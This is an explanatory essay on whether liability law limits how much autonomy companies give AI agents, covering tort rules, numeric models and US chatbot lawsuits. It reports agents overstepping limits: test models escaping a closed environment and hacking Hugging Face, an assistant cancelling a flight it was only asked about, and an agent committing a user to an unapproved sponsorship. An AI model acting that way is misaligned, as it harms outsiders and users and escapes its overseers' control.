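# Product Liability and the Limits Companies Place on AI Autonomy

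## Background: who pays when an AI agent causes harm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or changing files, rather than only answering questions. When one of those actions harms someone's health or finances, liability rules determine who bears the loss. It may be the company that built the agent, the business that deployed it, the person who gave it the task, or a bystander who was harmed. Companies know this before they release an agent, so liability rules may also affect how much they let it do.

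*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no widely accepted definition of "agent", and the two AI companies it quotes emphasise different things. OpenAI describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centres on a language model directing its own processes and use of tools. The feature that matters for liability is that an agent can place an order or change a file without a person performing that step. If a chatbot recommends the wrong train, the traveller has a chance to notice before buying a ticket, but may not have that chance if an agent buys it.

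### How much an agent may do alone

An agent's level of autonomy is how much it may do before a person must approve or take over. Engineers graded machines this way long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A shorter scale is enough for deciding who pays, because what matters most is whether a person saw the harmful step before the agent took it.

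| Level of autonomy | What the agent does | Asked to buy two theatre tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts for approval | Prepares each action and leaves it to a person to carry out | Finds seats and fills the basket; the user checks and pays |
| Acts but asks before risky steps | Works unaided until a step is costly or hard to undo | Compares sellers and reserves seats, then shows the date and price before paying |
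| Acts alone | Finishes the task without asking, though a person may watch or stop it | Pays, then sends the user a receipt |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for agents, belongs on the middle rung. According to Bot Mutiny's *United Bans AI Agents; OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as a fingerprint.

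Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot if the task is simple. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of tools and data an agent can use. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised and do no damage, while one with access to email, files and a bank account may ask for approval at every step. A company can therefore limit risk by withholding tools or adding approval steps, without using a less capable model.

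Companies do not fully control how much autonomy their products have in use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they had not simply stopped watching. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude itself made those classifications, and almost half the actions were software engineering, so the figures are a poor guide to agents that shop or manage prescriptions.

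An approval step also doesn't guarantee that anybody checked. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will approve actions carelessly, and that an agent may fail to recognise which steps are important enough to ask about. A confirmation screen that nobody reads prevents very little harm, but it may still help a company argue that the mistake was the user's.

### The parties

The developer is the company that trains a model or builds the agent on it. The deployer is the business that uses the agent for its own purposes or for its customers. The user gives the agent a task, and the outsider is someone the agent harms who had no previous dealings with it. One party can fill two roles. For example, a travel company that builds its own booking agent is both developer and deployer.

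The "developer" of an AI agent is often several firms. One may train the model, another adapt it, a third write the software that connects it to websites, and a fourth design the screen the user sees. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, calls this the "many hands" problem. An injured person may be unable to show which firm caused the harm, and businesses further down the chain often bear more than their share of the liability because they had little bargaining power when they negotiated their contracts.

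The agent itself does not pay, though some scholars have proposed giving AI systems a limited legal personality so that victims could claim against them directly. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that this would create more problems than it solves, because someone would have to define the agent's legal capacity, provide it with assets and represent it. Even if the agent had legal personality, the money would still have to come from a person or a company.

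Herbosch puts more weight on whether the person who suffers the loss chose to rely on the agent. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool made that choice, but a cyclist struck by a partly self-driving car did not, and she could hardly have taken precautions against a system she didn't know was there. People who choose an agent can compare products and use them carefully, so if they were well informed, the market might do much of what liability does. Herbosch doubts they can be, because developers cannot fully predict what their systems will do and so cannot fully warn anyone.

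### How a loss moves from one party to another

A person who suffers a loss bears it unless a rule shifts it to someone else. Tort law is the main body of such rules for people who may have no contract with each other. It lets an injured person claim compensation from someone legally responsible for the injury.

Claims are ordinarily based on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Interface describes a café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open while restocking, so that a customer falls in. The owner should have foreseen the danger and closed the hatch. The claimant normally has to prove the carelessness, which is difficult with agents because they reach their goals in ways nobody programmed. Interface concludes that many harms will be hard to foresee and therefore hard to call avoidable. Herbosch disagrees, at least for existing systems, arguing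 that the type of mistake is generally foreseeable even if nobody can predict the particular mistake. His view seems better for everyday errors, since the developer of a booking agent can know that some customers will get the wrong date without knowing which ones.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. It usually applies only to dangerous things and activities. Interface's examples are a dog that bites despite its owner's precautions and an accident at a well-run chemical plant.

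The two rules give companies different reasons to be careful. Suppose one ticket order in a thousand goes wrong and costs $3,000, for an expected loss of $3 an order. A confirmation screen would catch half the mistakes but cost the company $1 an order in abandoned sales. Under strict liability, the company adds the screen because it saves $1.50 an order in expected losses. If losses stay with buyers, the company loses $1 an order by adding the screen, unless customers would otherwise hear about the mistakes and go elsewhere. Under negligence, the company adds the screen if it expects a court to find it careless without one, and buyers then bear the remaining $1.50. Herbosch points out a further weakness of negligence, which is that a company that has taken reasonable care has no reason to cut back an activity that remains risky even when done carefully.

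Product liability makes those who sell or distribute a defective product pay for the injury it causes. Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. A phone charger has a manufacturing defect if, unlike others of its model, it leaves the factory with a loose wire. It has a design defect if its design makes every charger of that model overheat. It has a warning defect if it is safe in the open air but dangerous when covered, and is sold without a warning not to cover it.

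Agents fit this scheme imperfectly. Copies of a program are normally identical, so a fault in one appears in all of them, which suggests a design defect. Herbosch nevertheless argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The classification can change what a claimant has to prove. Design defects bear most directly on autonomy, because letting an agent pay without asking is a design decision, and a claimant could argue that this decision is the defect.

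Many mistakes by AI agents will lose people money without injuring anyone or damaging property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. Courts have generally been slower to compensate it under tort law than injury or property damage, partly because they fear that a single error could lead to unlimited claims. Contracts and consumer-protection rules may cover some of these losses.

All these are private claims. The injured party brings them after the harm and receives any compensation, and a loss too small to justify a lawyer may never reach a court. A public regulator, by contrast, can set conditions before a product goes on sale, order a company to stop, or impose a fine that goes to the state, often before anybody has suffered a loss. A company can satisfy its regulator and still lose a private lawsuit. It presumably cares about its total exposure, which is the money it can expect to lose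 to claims, penalties and legal costs if it releases a product.

### Three cases

Three invented cases show how much depends on the kind of harm and on who suffers it.

In Case A, a user asks a shopping agent to buy tickets, and it spends $3,000 on non-refundable ones for the wrong date. The loss is purely economic and falls on someone who chose to use the agent. Smaller versions of this have apparently happened. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collects complaints, mostly from users' posts, about an assistant called Instinct. One user asked only for a flight's cancellation terms, and the assistant cancelled the flight. Another faced a $200 charge over a restaurant booking he had not authorised. The user tends to bear the cost at first, because banks treat an agent's purchase as authorised by its owner, according to a security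 executive in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* Google's payment protocol can show what information each participant received, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes it as no help when an agent buys something the user did not approve.

In Case B, a health agent reorders a user's medicine at the wrong dose, and the user takes it and ends up in hospital. Tort law compensates bodily injury more readily than any other harm, so the harder question is who should pay, rather than whether anyone should. The agent made the error, but a pharmacy presumably filled the order, and the user might have noticed the dose on the label.

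In Case C, an agent working on a task breaks into an outside company's server. It destroys nothing, but the company must pay for an investigation to find that out. The victim never chose the agent, and its loss is again mostly money. A similar incident happened in July 2026. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment when they found a way onto the internet and, in pursuit of their test goal, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with public models, and says the assessment is still under way. One of the models had not yet been released, so keeping a product off the market would not have protected Hugging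 Face from it.

Who pays in each case can depend on the agent's level of autonomy. If the user in Case A saw the wrong date on a confirmation screen and pressed the button anyway, the claim against the developer looks much weaker than if the agent paid without asking. Interface proposes that the law shift responsibility from users to developers as users lose control. Users would always keep some responsibility, because those with nothing to lose might use agents carelessly. Interface expects developers to respond by favouring agents with explicit control points, such as approval for payments. It also repeats a concern raised about self-driving cars, that manufacturers worried about liability will scale back new features, but acknowledges that the evidence is limited.

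A company may require users to approve an AI agent's actions for reasons other than legal liability. Customers may want the approval step, or the agent may be too unreliable to act without it. Other businesses also limit what agents can do. Bot Mutiny reports that United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block personal AI agents from booking flights, partly because of unintended purchases. Cautious products are therefore easier to find than liability ceilings, where expected legal liability alone stops a company from releasing more autonomy.

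The prospect of paying damages may make companies hold back what they release. That restraint could protect the ticket buyer and the patient from harm. It could also deprive people of useful agents, or leave the riskiest systems in use inside the companies that built them and among the models that anyone can download.

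## What it means for liability to cap autonomy

A liability ceiling is the highest level of autonomy a company releases when expected legal liability, and no other constraint, stops it from going higher. For example, liability caps the autonomy of a shopping agent that asks before it pays if the company would have let it pay without asking had it expected less liability. Whether a ceiling exists therefore depends on what the company would have done in other circumstances, which nobody can observe directly.

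Some writers assume that liability limits autonomy. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes AI agents that hold money and trade on a blockchain. Xu predicts that creators or operators who bear full liability for an agent "will maintain tight control to minimize liability exposure". Xu offers no evidence for this prediction and uses it to argue for shifting liability to insurers and to collateral that the agents would put up.

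### Other reasons to stop at the same level

One way to separate the possible causes of a cap is to imagine that a company's liability exposure fell to zero and nothing else changed. A company under a legal ban would still have to limit autonomy, because the ban makes the higher level illegal, whereas liability only makes it more expensive. (Fines blur this difference, since a rich company may treat them as a price.) A company facing a technical limit would also hold back. If an agent books the wrong date one time in five, few people will let it pay unsupervised, whoever bears the loss.

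Reputation is harder to separate from liability, because an accident that leads to a lawsuit usually brings bad publicity as well. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) treats the expected cost of claims as an economic baseline, with reputation and ethics as further motives. Companies may not separate these motives themselves. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company warns that if safety measures fall behind its models, the result could be "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". When a company with those worries holds back a feature, an outsider can't tell which worry led to the decision.

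A voluntary safety policy differs from a liability ceiling if the company would follow the policy even if it owed victims nothing. But a company may also adopt a policy on its lawyers' advice, to have something to show a court, and in that case liability is limiting the AI's autonomy through the policy.

### Other ways to deal with exposure

Even a company heavily exposed to liability does not have to reduce its agent's autonomy. It can take more care, for example by testing for longer, monitoring the agent or limiting how much the agent can spend. It can raise its price to cover the claims, which leaves the agent as autonomous as before but means fewer people use it. It can also buy insurance or warn users about the agent's limitations.

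Companies can also limit their liability by contract. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds that companies selling AI legal help frequently do this in their terms of service. Such terms can reduce what a customer recovers, but they don't bind an outsider whose server an agent breaks into, because the outsider never agreed to them. Even against customers, the protection may be unreliable. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* lists contract protections among the uncertainties that Anthropic disclosed to investors.

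Adding a human approver who takes the blame is the response most easily mistaken for real restraint. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that current rules expose the supervisor who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error. An approval step may therefore reduce the company's liability much more than it reduces harm. This option disappears at full autonomy because, as *Embodied AI* (2025) points out about AI-controlled robots and vehicles, there is no human in the loop to hold liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) would hold the developer liable where an agent planned its work much as an independent contractor does.

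### The company's choice in numbers

A small model shows when exposure leads a company to restrict autonomy and when it doesn't. The company picks a level of autonomy, *a*, and an amount of care, *x*, to make the following sum as large as possible:

*V*(*a*) − *c*(*x*) − *s* × *H*(*a*, *x*)

Here *V* is the revenue from the agent, *c* is the cost of care, and *H* is the harm the agent is expected to cause. The company expects to pay for a share, *s*, of that harm. The figures below are invented, with care held at a basic level that costs nothing extra.

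| Level of autonomy | Revenue | Expected harm | Profit if the company pays for all harm | Profit if it pays for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts for approval | $20m | $1m | $19m | $19.8m |
| Acts but asks before risky steps | $50m | $10m | $40m | $48m |
| Acts alone | $80m | $60m | $20m | $68m |

A company that pays for all the harm chooses the middle level, because the top level adds $30m of revenue but $50m of harm. The middle level is also best for everyone taken together, provided that revenue is a fair measure of what the agent is worth to its users. If victims recover only 20% of their losses, the extra harm costs the company $10m, so the company releases the top level. In this example, liability doesn't limit autonomy if the company expects to pay for less than 60% of the harm, even though it may lose many lawsuits.

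More care can remove the ceiling. Suppose $15m of monitoring would cut the expected harm at the top level from $60m to $20m. A company that pays for all harm would earn $45m at the top level with monitoring, compared with $40m at the middle level, so it releases the more autonomous agent and monitors it. A company that pays for only 20% of the harm would save $8m in claims by spending $15m on monitoring, so it releases the top-level agent without monitoring.

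Two constraints can operate at once. In the same example, suppose the company pays for all harm and would also lose $10m in sales from bad publicity at the top level. Without liability, it would still gain $20m by moving up from the middle level, so liability keeps it there. If the lost sales came to $35m, the company would stay at the middle level even without liability, so there would be no liability ceiling.

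Liability can also set the ceiling too low. Suppose the top level gives outsiders $30m of benefit that the company can't charge for. Herbosch's example is the future reduction in accidents as self-driving cars improve. The top level is now worth $50m to everyone combined, against $40m for the middle, but the company still stops at the middle because its own profits haven't changed. It has to pay for the harm it does to outsiders but earns nothing from the benefit. Herbosch concludes that society should sometimes bear part of the risk. Companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate such benefits, though, and future benefits are much harder to check than medical costs from past injuries.

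The human approver can cause a similar problem. Suppose the company pays for all of the harm at the top level but only 20% at the middle level, because users approved the risky steps. It earns $48m at the middle level. Suppose a better model then reduces the top level's expected harm to $35m. The top level is now worth $45m overall, compared with $40m for the middle level, but the company would earn only $45m there. It therefore withholds the better product, because users pay for most of the harm at the middle level.

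### Care and the amount of activity

These calculations assume that the company pays whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, the outcome depends on what courts count as carelessness. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver who takes due care is not liable for the accidents that still happen, so she has no financial reason to consider the danger to pedestrians when she decides whether to make a trip. As a result, she drives carefully but too much. Under strict liability she pays for every accident, so she makes the trip only if it is worth more to her than the expected harm.

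Suppose that *y* trips made with care *x* are worth *u*(*x*, *y*) to the driver and cause expected losses of *y* × *l*(*x*). Under strict liability, she bears those losses, so she maximises *u*(*x*, *y*) − *y* × *l*(*x*), which is also the social objective. Under negligence, she does not bear them once she meets the standard of care, so she adds trips until another would bring her no benefit.

The ticket agent in the earlier example still causes $1.50 of expected loss per order after its developer adds a confirmation screen. Under negligence, a developer that has met the standard of care doesn't pay for that loss, so it gains from an order that earns it even 50 cents. Under strict liability, it would turn down any order that earned it less than $1.50.

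Shavell's conclusion is most secure when the victims are strangers. Customers who know how risky each seller is will avoid the dangerous ones, so sellers will take the right amount of care even without liability. If customers know only the average risk, a careful seller can't charge more for its care, so some liability is needed. If they misjudge even the average, they buy too much or too little under negligence, and only strict liability corrects both the level of care and the quantity bought. Buyers of a new kind of agent probably often misjudge the average risk.

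Strict liability has its own weakness when users also affect the risk, because compensation can leave them little reason to use the product less. In Shavell's example, the owner of a power mower has no reason to mow less often if he will receive compensation for any injury as long as he mows carefully. Likewise, a user who can count on a refund for every mistaken purchase has little reason to have the agent make fewer purchases.

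Courts generally don't consider how much someone does an activity when judging negligence. Shavell suggests this is because they would otherwise have to decide, for example, how many miles a person ought to drive. He adds that companies will tend to choose badly on anything else the negligence standard omits, such as how much safety research to do. Whether negligence can cap autonomy therefore depends on whether courts examine autonomy when deciding if a company was careless.

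Courts would probably examine some decisions about an agent's autonomy, since a claimant can easily describe a safer alternative to an agent that pays without confirmation. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that human oversight mechanisms are concrete evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. A court seems less likely to decide how many hours a day an agent should run, or how many people should have one.

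In the invented example, the difference determines which level of autonomy the company chooses. Herbosch describes the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, under which omitting a precaution is careless only if it would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Moving from the top level to the middle costs the company $30m and prevents $50m of harm, so a court that applied the test to autonomy would find the top level careless. The company would earn $20m at the top level after paying damages and $50m at the middle level, where it would owe nothing, so it would choose the middle. If the court took the level of autonomy as given and asked only about testing, a company that had tested properly would owe nothing at any level, so it would choose the top one and earn $80m.

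Negligence may do better than strict liability when outsiders benefit. If the court counted the $30m of outside benefit from the top level, stepping down would cost $60m to prevent $50m of harm. Releasing the top level would then not be negligent, so the company could do so without paying for the harm. Judges would have to estimate benefits that are hard to measure, but under strict liability they would have no reason to consider those benefits at all.

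Strict liability may also be hard to obtain outside product liability. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticises courts for generally reserving it for dangerous activities that are also uncommon. If courts keep that restriction, strict liability will become harder to apply to the use of AI agents as that use becomes more common.

### Companies that cannot pay

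Liability also deters a company less when the harm it might cause exceeds what it owns. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Since he can't lose more than he has, he treats the $100,000 as if it were $30,000. For the same reason, an electric utility with assets of $100m may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on its safety.

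Suppose the $60m of expected harm at the top level comes from a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $60bn disaster, and the company owns $10bn. It can pay at most $10bn, so its expected payment is $10m. If it can pay for the smaller accidents at the middle level in full, it earns $40m there and $70m at the top, so it picks the top level, even though the danger to everyone else is the same as before. Full liability would keep the company at the middle level only if it owned more than $40bn.

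This looks much like the case in which victims recover only 20% of their losses, but the remedies differ. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who can't pay from those who are never held responsible. Better records of an agent's actions would help a victim prove a claim but wouldn't give an insolvent company more money. For insolvency, Shavell considers compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements and direct safety regulation, among other measures. He later warned, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), that financial requirements can undesirably keep some parties out of an activity.

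The problem is less severe under negligence. Suppose a company owns $30m, and $2m of testing would halve a 10% chance of causing $100m of harm. Under strict liability, testing reduces the company's own expected loss by 5% of $30m, or $1.5m, so it doesn't test. Under negligence, testing frees it from liability and saves it 10% of $30m, or $3m, so it does. Negligence has this advantage only for precautions that courts examine. The advantage may also depend on whether care costs money. MacMinn (2002) notes in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that Shavell's analysis assumes it doesn't, but testing an AI agent does.

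The set of judgment-proof AI companies has changed quickly. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, judged from mid-2025 figures that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20bn claim, but that many start-ups plausibly couldn't. Anthropic, then valued at about $60bn, was a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money. It has since raised $65bn in a single funding round at a valuation of $965bn, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic now looks able to pay a $20bn claim, although it presumably raised that money to spend it, and its valuation would probably fall after a disaster.

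Much smaller companies can release agents too. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* describes start-ups that can serve thousands of users cheaply but may not have the assets to cover even a fraction of the damage from a systematic error.

Trout nevertheless doubts that inability to pay is the main distortion among leading AI companies. Shavell's model counts only the money a company has now, but managers may also care about future profits and the company's survival, which could make them more careful than the model predicts. Trout gives more weight to the race for market share, which can make them less careful. In the invented example, full liability keeps the company at the middle level only while moving up would bring in less than $50m in extra revenue. If a rival is about to take its customers, moving up may be worth more than that, and the company would then move up even though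 the law had not changed.

### Five premises

The claim that liability makes AI safer by limiting autonomy depends on five premises. The first three are about whether liability limits autonomy, and the other two are about whether that limit reduces harm overall.

1. **Exposure exists.** Victims must have claims that they can prove and collect on. A theoretical right to sue is not enough if the company expects to pay only a small share of the harm.

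2. **Exposure rises with autonomy.** Anthropic's prospectus supports this up to a point. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) quotes its warning that autonomous capabilities "could increase the potential for harm", and reports that the company considers the legal framework uncertain. But companies must disclose potential risks to investors, and Ortutay counts 93 pages of them in Anthropic's 335-page filing. This is weak evidence of what managers actually expect to pay. Exposure could even fall if a more autonomous agent made fewer mistakes than one that relied on distracted users.

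3. **Companies respond by restricting autonomy.** They might instead raise prices, buy insurance, improve the agent or rewrite their contracts.

4. **Restriction reduces harm.** An approval screen that nobody reads fails this test, and holding back an agent that is safer than the person it would replace makes matters worse.

5. **The harm does not reappear elsewhere.** A company may use internally a system that it considers too risky to sell. Customers who can't buy an autonomous agent may build one from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and then there may be no company with enough money to sue.

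## When an AI agent counts as a defective product in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and judges have made much of it case by case, so the same AI agent could count as a product in one state but not in another. The basic requirements are similar everywhere. The injured person must show that a business sold or distributed a product, that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, and that tort law compensates for that kind of harm. If the claim fails, the company may still face a negligence claim, which doesn't depend on whether software is a product.

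### Product, service or speech

Product liability law developed around objects such as cars and bottles. Companies deliver software over the internet and keep changing it, which makes it look more like a service, and people harmed by a service normally have to prove negligence. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) treats whether software is a product as an open question and describes conflicting rulings. A Missouri appeals court decided in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California treated certain design features of social media platforms as products. A California state court held that same year that the platforms were not products, but it let negligence claims against them continue.

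The first major ruling on a chatbot built on a large language model favored the plaintiff. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

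*Garcia* is limited authority because the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss and so had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true. The court never decided whether the chatbot was defective or caused the death. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

Free speech remains a serious defence for chatbots. Ramakrishnan points to a 1991 decision in which a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for an encyclopedia with dangerously wrong information about mushrooms. OpenAI now makes a related argument in Florida, where three suits allege that ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company contends that chatbots are not liable for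 the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT cannot be a product. A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

The defence that an AI's output is speech probably weakens as an agent does more. An agent that sends a pharmacy an order for the wrong dose has carried out a transaction, which is harder to call speech than a chatbot's answer naming the wrong dose.

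### Where the chatbot suits stand

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best known of the cases still in progress. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. They allege that OpenAI had technology to cut off users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. This allegation helps the family's design claim because it identifies a safer version that the company already knew how to build. In its answer, OpenAI alleges that Adam had a pre-existing mental illness, which bears on whether its product caused his death.

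At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that *Raine* and similar suits proceed together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 suits, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. The group has since grown. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 in December, though no other outlet seems to have confirmed that number. The court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product. Its ruling will matter more than most because it will cover so many cases and because the two California courts treated social media so differently.

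Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, which is a consumer protection issue rather than a defect claim. They also raise the danger of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The private suits are almost all about conversations, so anyone predicting how courts will treat an agent that takes actions has to reason from those cases.

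### Whether the agent should have asked first

American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the risk-utility test, jurors compare the dangers of a design with its benefits. California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, is unusually favourable to the plaintiff. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The company then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider the severity and likelihood of the harm, whether a safer alternative was feasible, how much that alternative would have cost, and what other disadvantages it would have had. Many other states leave the burden with the plaintiff, who must show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

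For an agent that acts without human approval, the obvious alternative design is the same agent with an approval step. This is almost certainly feasible, since ChatGPT Wallet requires approval before every purchase and Claude Code requires it by default. The parties will dispute how much less useful the approval step makes the agent.

Suppose a health agent places a million medicine orders a year and gets the dose wrong in 100 of them, causing an average of $40,000 in harm each time. The expected harm is $4 an order. A screen that shows the old dose beside the new one would prevent 60% of these injuries, saving $2.40 an order, and would take the user a few seconds to read, worth perhaps 15 cents. On those figures, the agent without the screen looks defective. Suppose instead the plaintiff argues that the agent should have asked before each of the 40 steps in an order. That would cost the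 user $6 an order, more than the expected harm, and people would soon stop reading the questions. Plaintiffs will therefore do best to propose one question at the step that matters. The test gives companies a reason to build agents that ask before risky steps, but little reason to retreat to agents that only draft.

An approval step defeats the purpose of some agents. If a company sells an agent to respond to network attacks at night, a version that waits for someone to wake up and approve its actions is a different and much worse product. A plaintiff would need to propose another alternative, such as a spending limit or narrower access to files. Ramakrishnan notes that if nobody can suggest a safer design, courts will rarely find a product defective unless its social value is very low. A useful agent with a danger that no one knows how to remove would usually not be found defective.

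Although lawyers call product liability "strict", a company whose product passes the risk-utility test is not liable for the accidents that still happen, much as under negligence. The company therefore has too little reason to limit how much the agent is used, which is Shavell's problem of too much activity. But a claim that the agent should have asked before acting puts its level of autonomy directly before the jury.

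Under the other test, the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raine family relies on this idea too, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Most people would probably expect an agent to check with them before it spends $3,000. But expectations depend on what people are used to. If agents that pay without asking become common, consumers will stop expecting a confirmation screen, and a company could speed up that change by advertising that its agent never interrupts.

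Even then, a user who expects the agent to pay without asking does not expect it to buy for the wrong date. She can argue that the error itself fell below what she was entitled to expect, without having to show the jury a better design. Her argument is stronger if she told the agent to ask before spending more than $100. Masterman and Viscusi, two legal scholars whom Ramakrishnan cites, would apply the test only to products about which consumers have such clear expectations.

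*Acting with AI* uses an incident first reported by the New York Times to show how unclear instructions can be. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to approach people, but it had never shown him the sponsorship. *Acting with AI* would have courts use the interaction log to find where an agent departed from its task. A court would then naturally look for an approval step, and its absence would count against the developer.

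The expectations test helps bystanders much less, because they have no expectations of a product they have never seen. After a bomber turned fertiliser into a weapon, a federal appeals court dismissed the victims' claim against the manufacturer because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. A similar problem could arise in one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a suit on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after the chatbot allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. The son was the user, so jurors who considered only users' expectations would focus on him rather than on his victim.

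### Designed or discovered

Scholars disagree about whether defect law fits AI models at all. Catherine Sharkey, the most prominent defender of the idea, argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) that product liability can handle systems that learn. Her model is medical devices, where federal regulation and private lawsuits already work together. Developers decide how to clean the training data, which settings to use and how to test the result, and she thinks a plaintiff can cite any of these choices to support a product claim.

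Ramakrishnan accepts that these choices matter but thinks the product framework distorts them. Training is an automated search by trial and error, so developers discover a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, more than they design them. If a developer tested too little and released a model with a hidden dangerous tendency, asking jurors about "an alternative design" is confusing because the real complaint is about the testing. In other cases nothing is wrong with the product, but the company's staff may have missed signs that a customer was misusing it.

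The framework can also damage a good negligence claim. In a case about a General Motors Blazer, a California appeals court reasoned that if the car's design was not defective, the company could not have been negligent in designing it. Jurors who see no design defect in an AI model might likewise clear a careless developer of negligence.

This objection is weakest when applied to autonomy. People decide whether the software can complete a payment without approval and write that decision into ordinary code, so it is clearly a design choice. The objection is somewhat stronger at the middle level of autonomy, where the model itself often determines which steps are risky enough to need approval. If it fails to request approval, the fault lies in learned behaviour, and the developer's testing is the sensible thing to examine.

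### Whether asking would have helped

The plaintiff must also show that the flaw caused the injury. Suppose buyers shown a confirmation screen catch 40% of wrong dates. A buyer who relies on that figure alone cannot show that a screen would probably have prevented her loss, so she and every other buyer in her position would lose. If buyers caught 60%, all of them could win. A modest difference in how carefully people read could therefore decide whether a company pays for nearly all of these errors or almost none.

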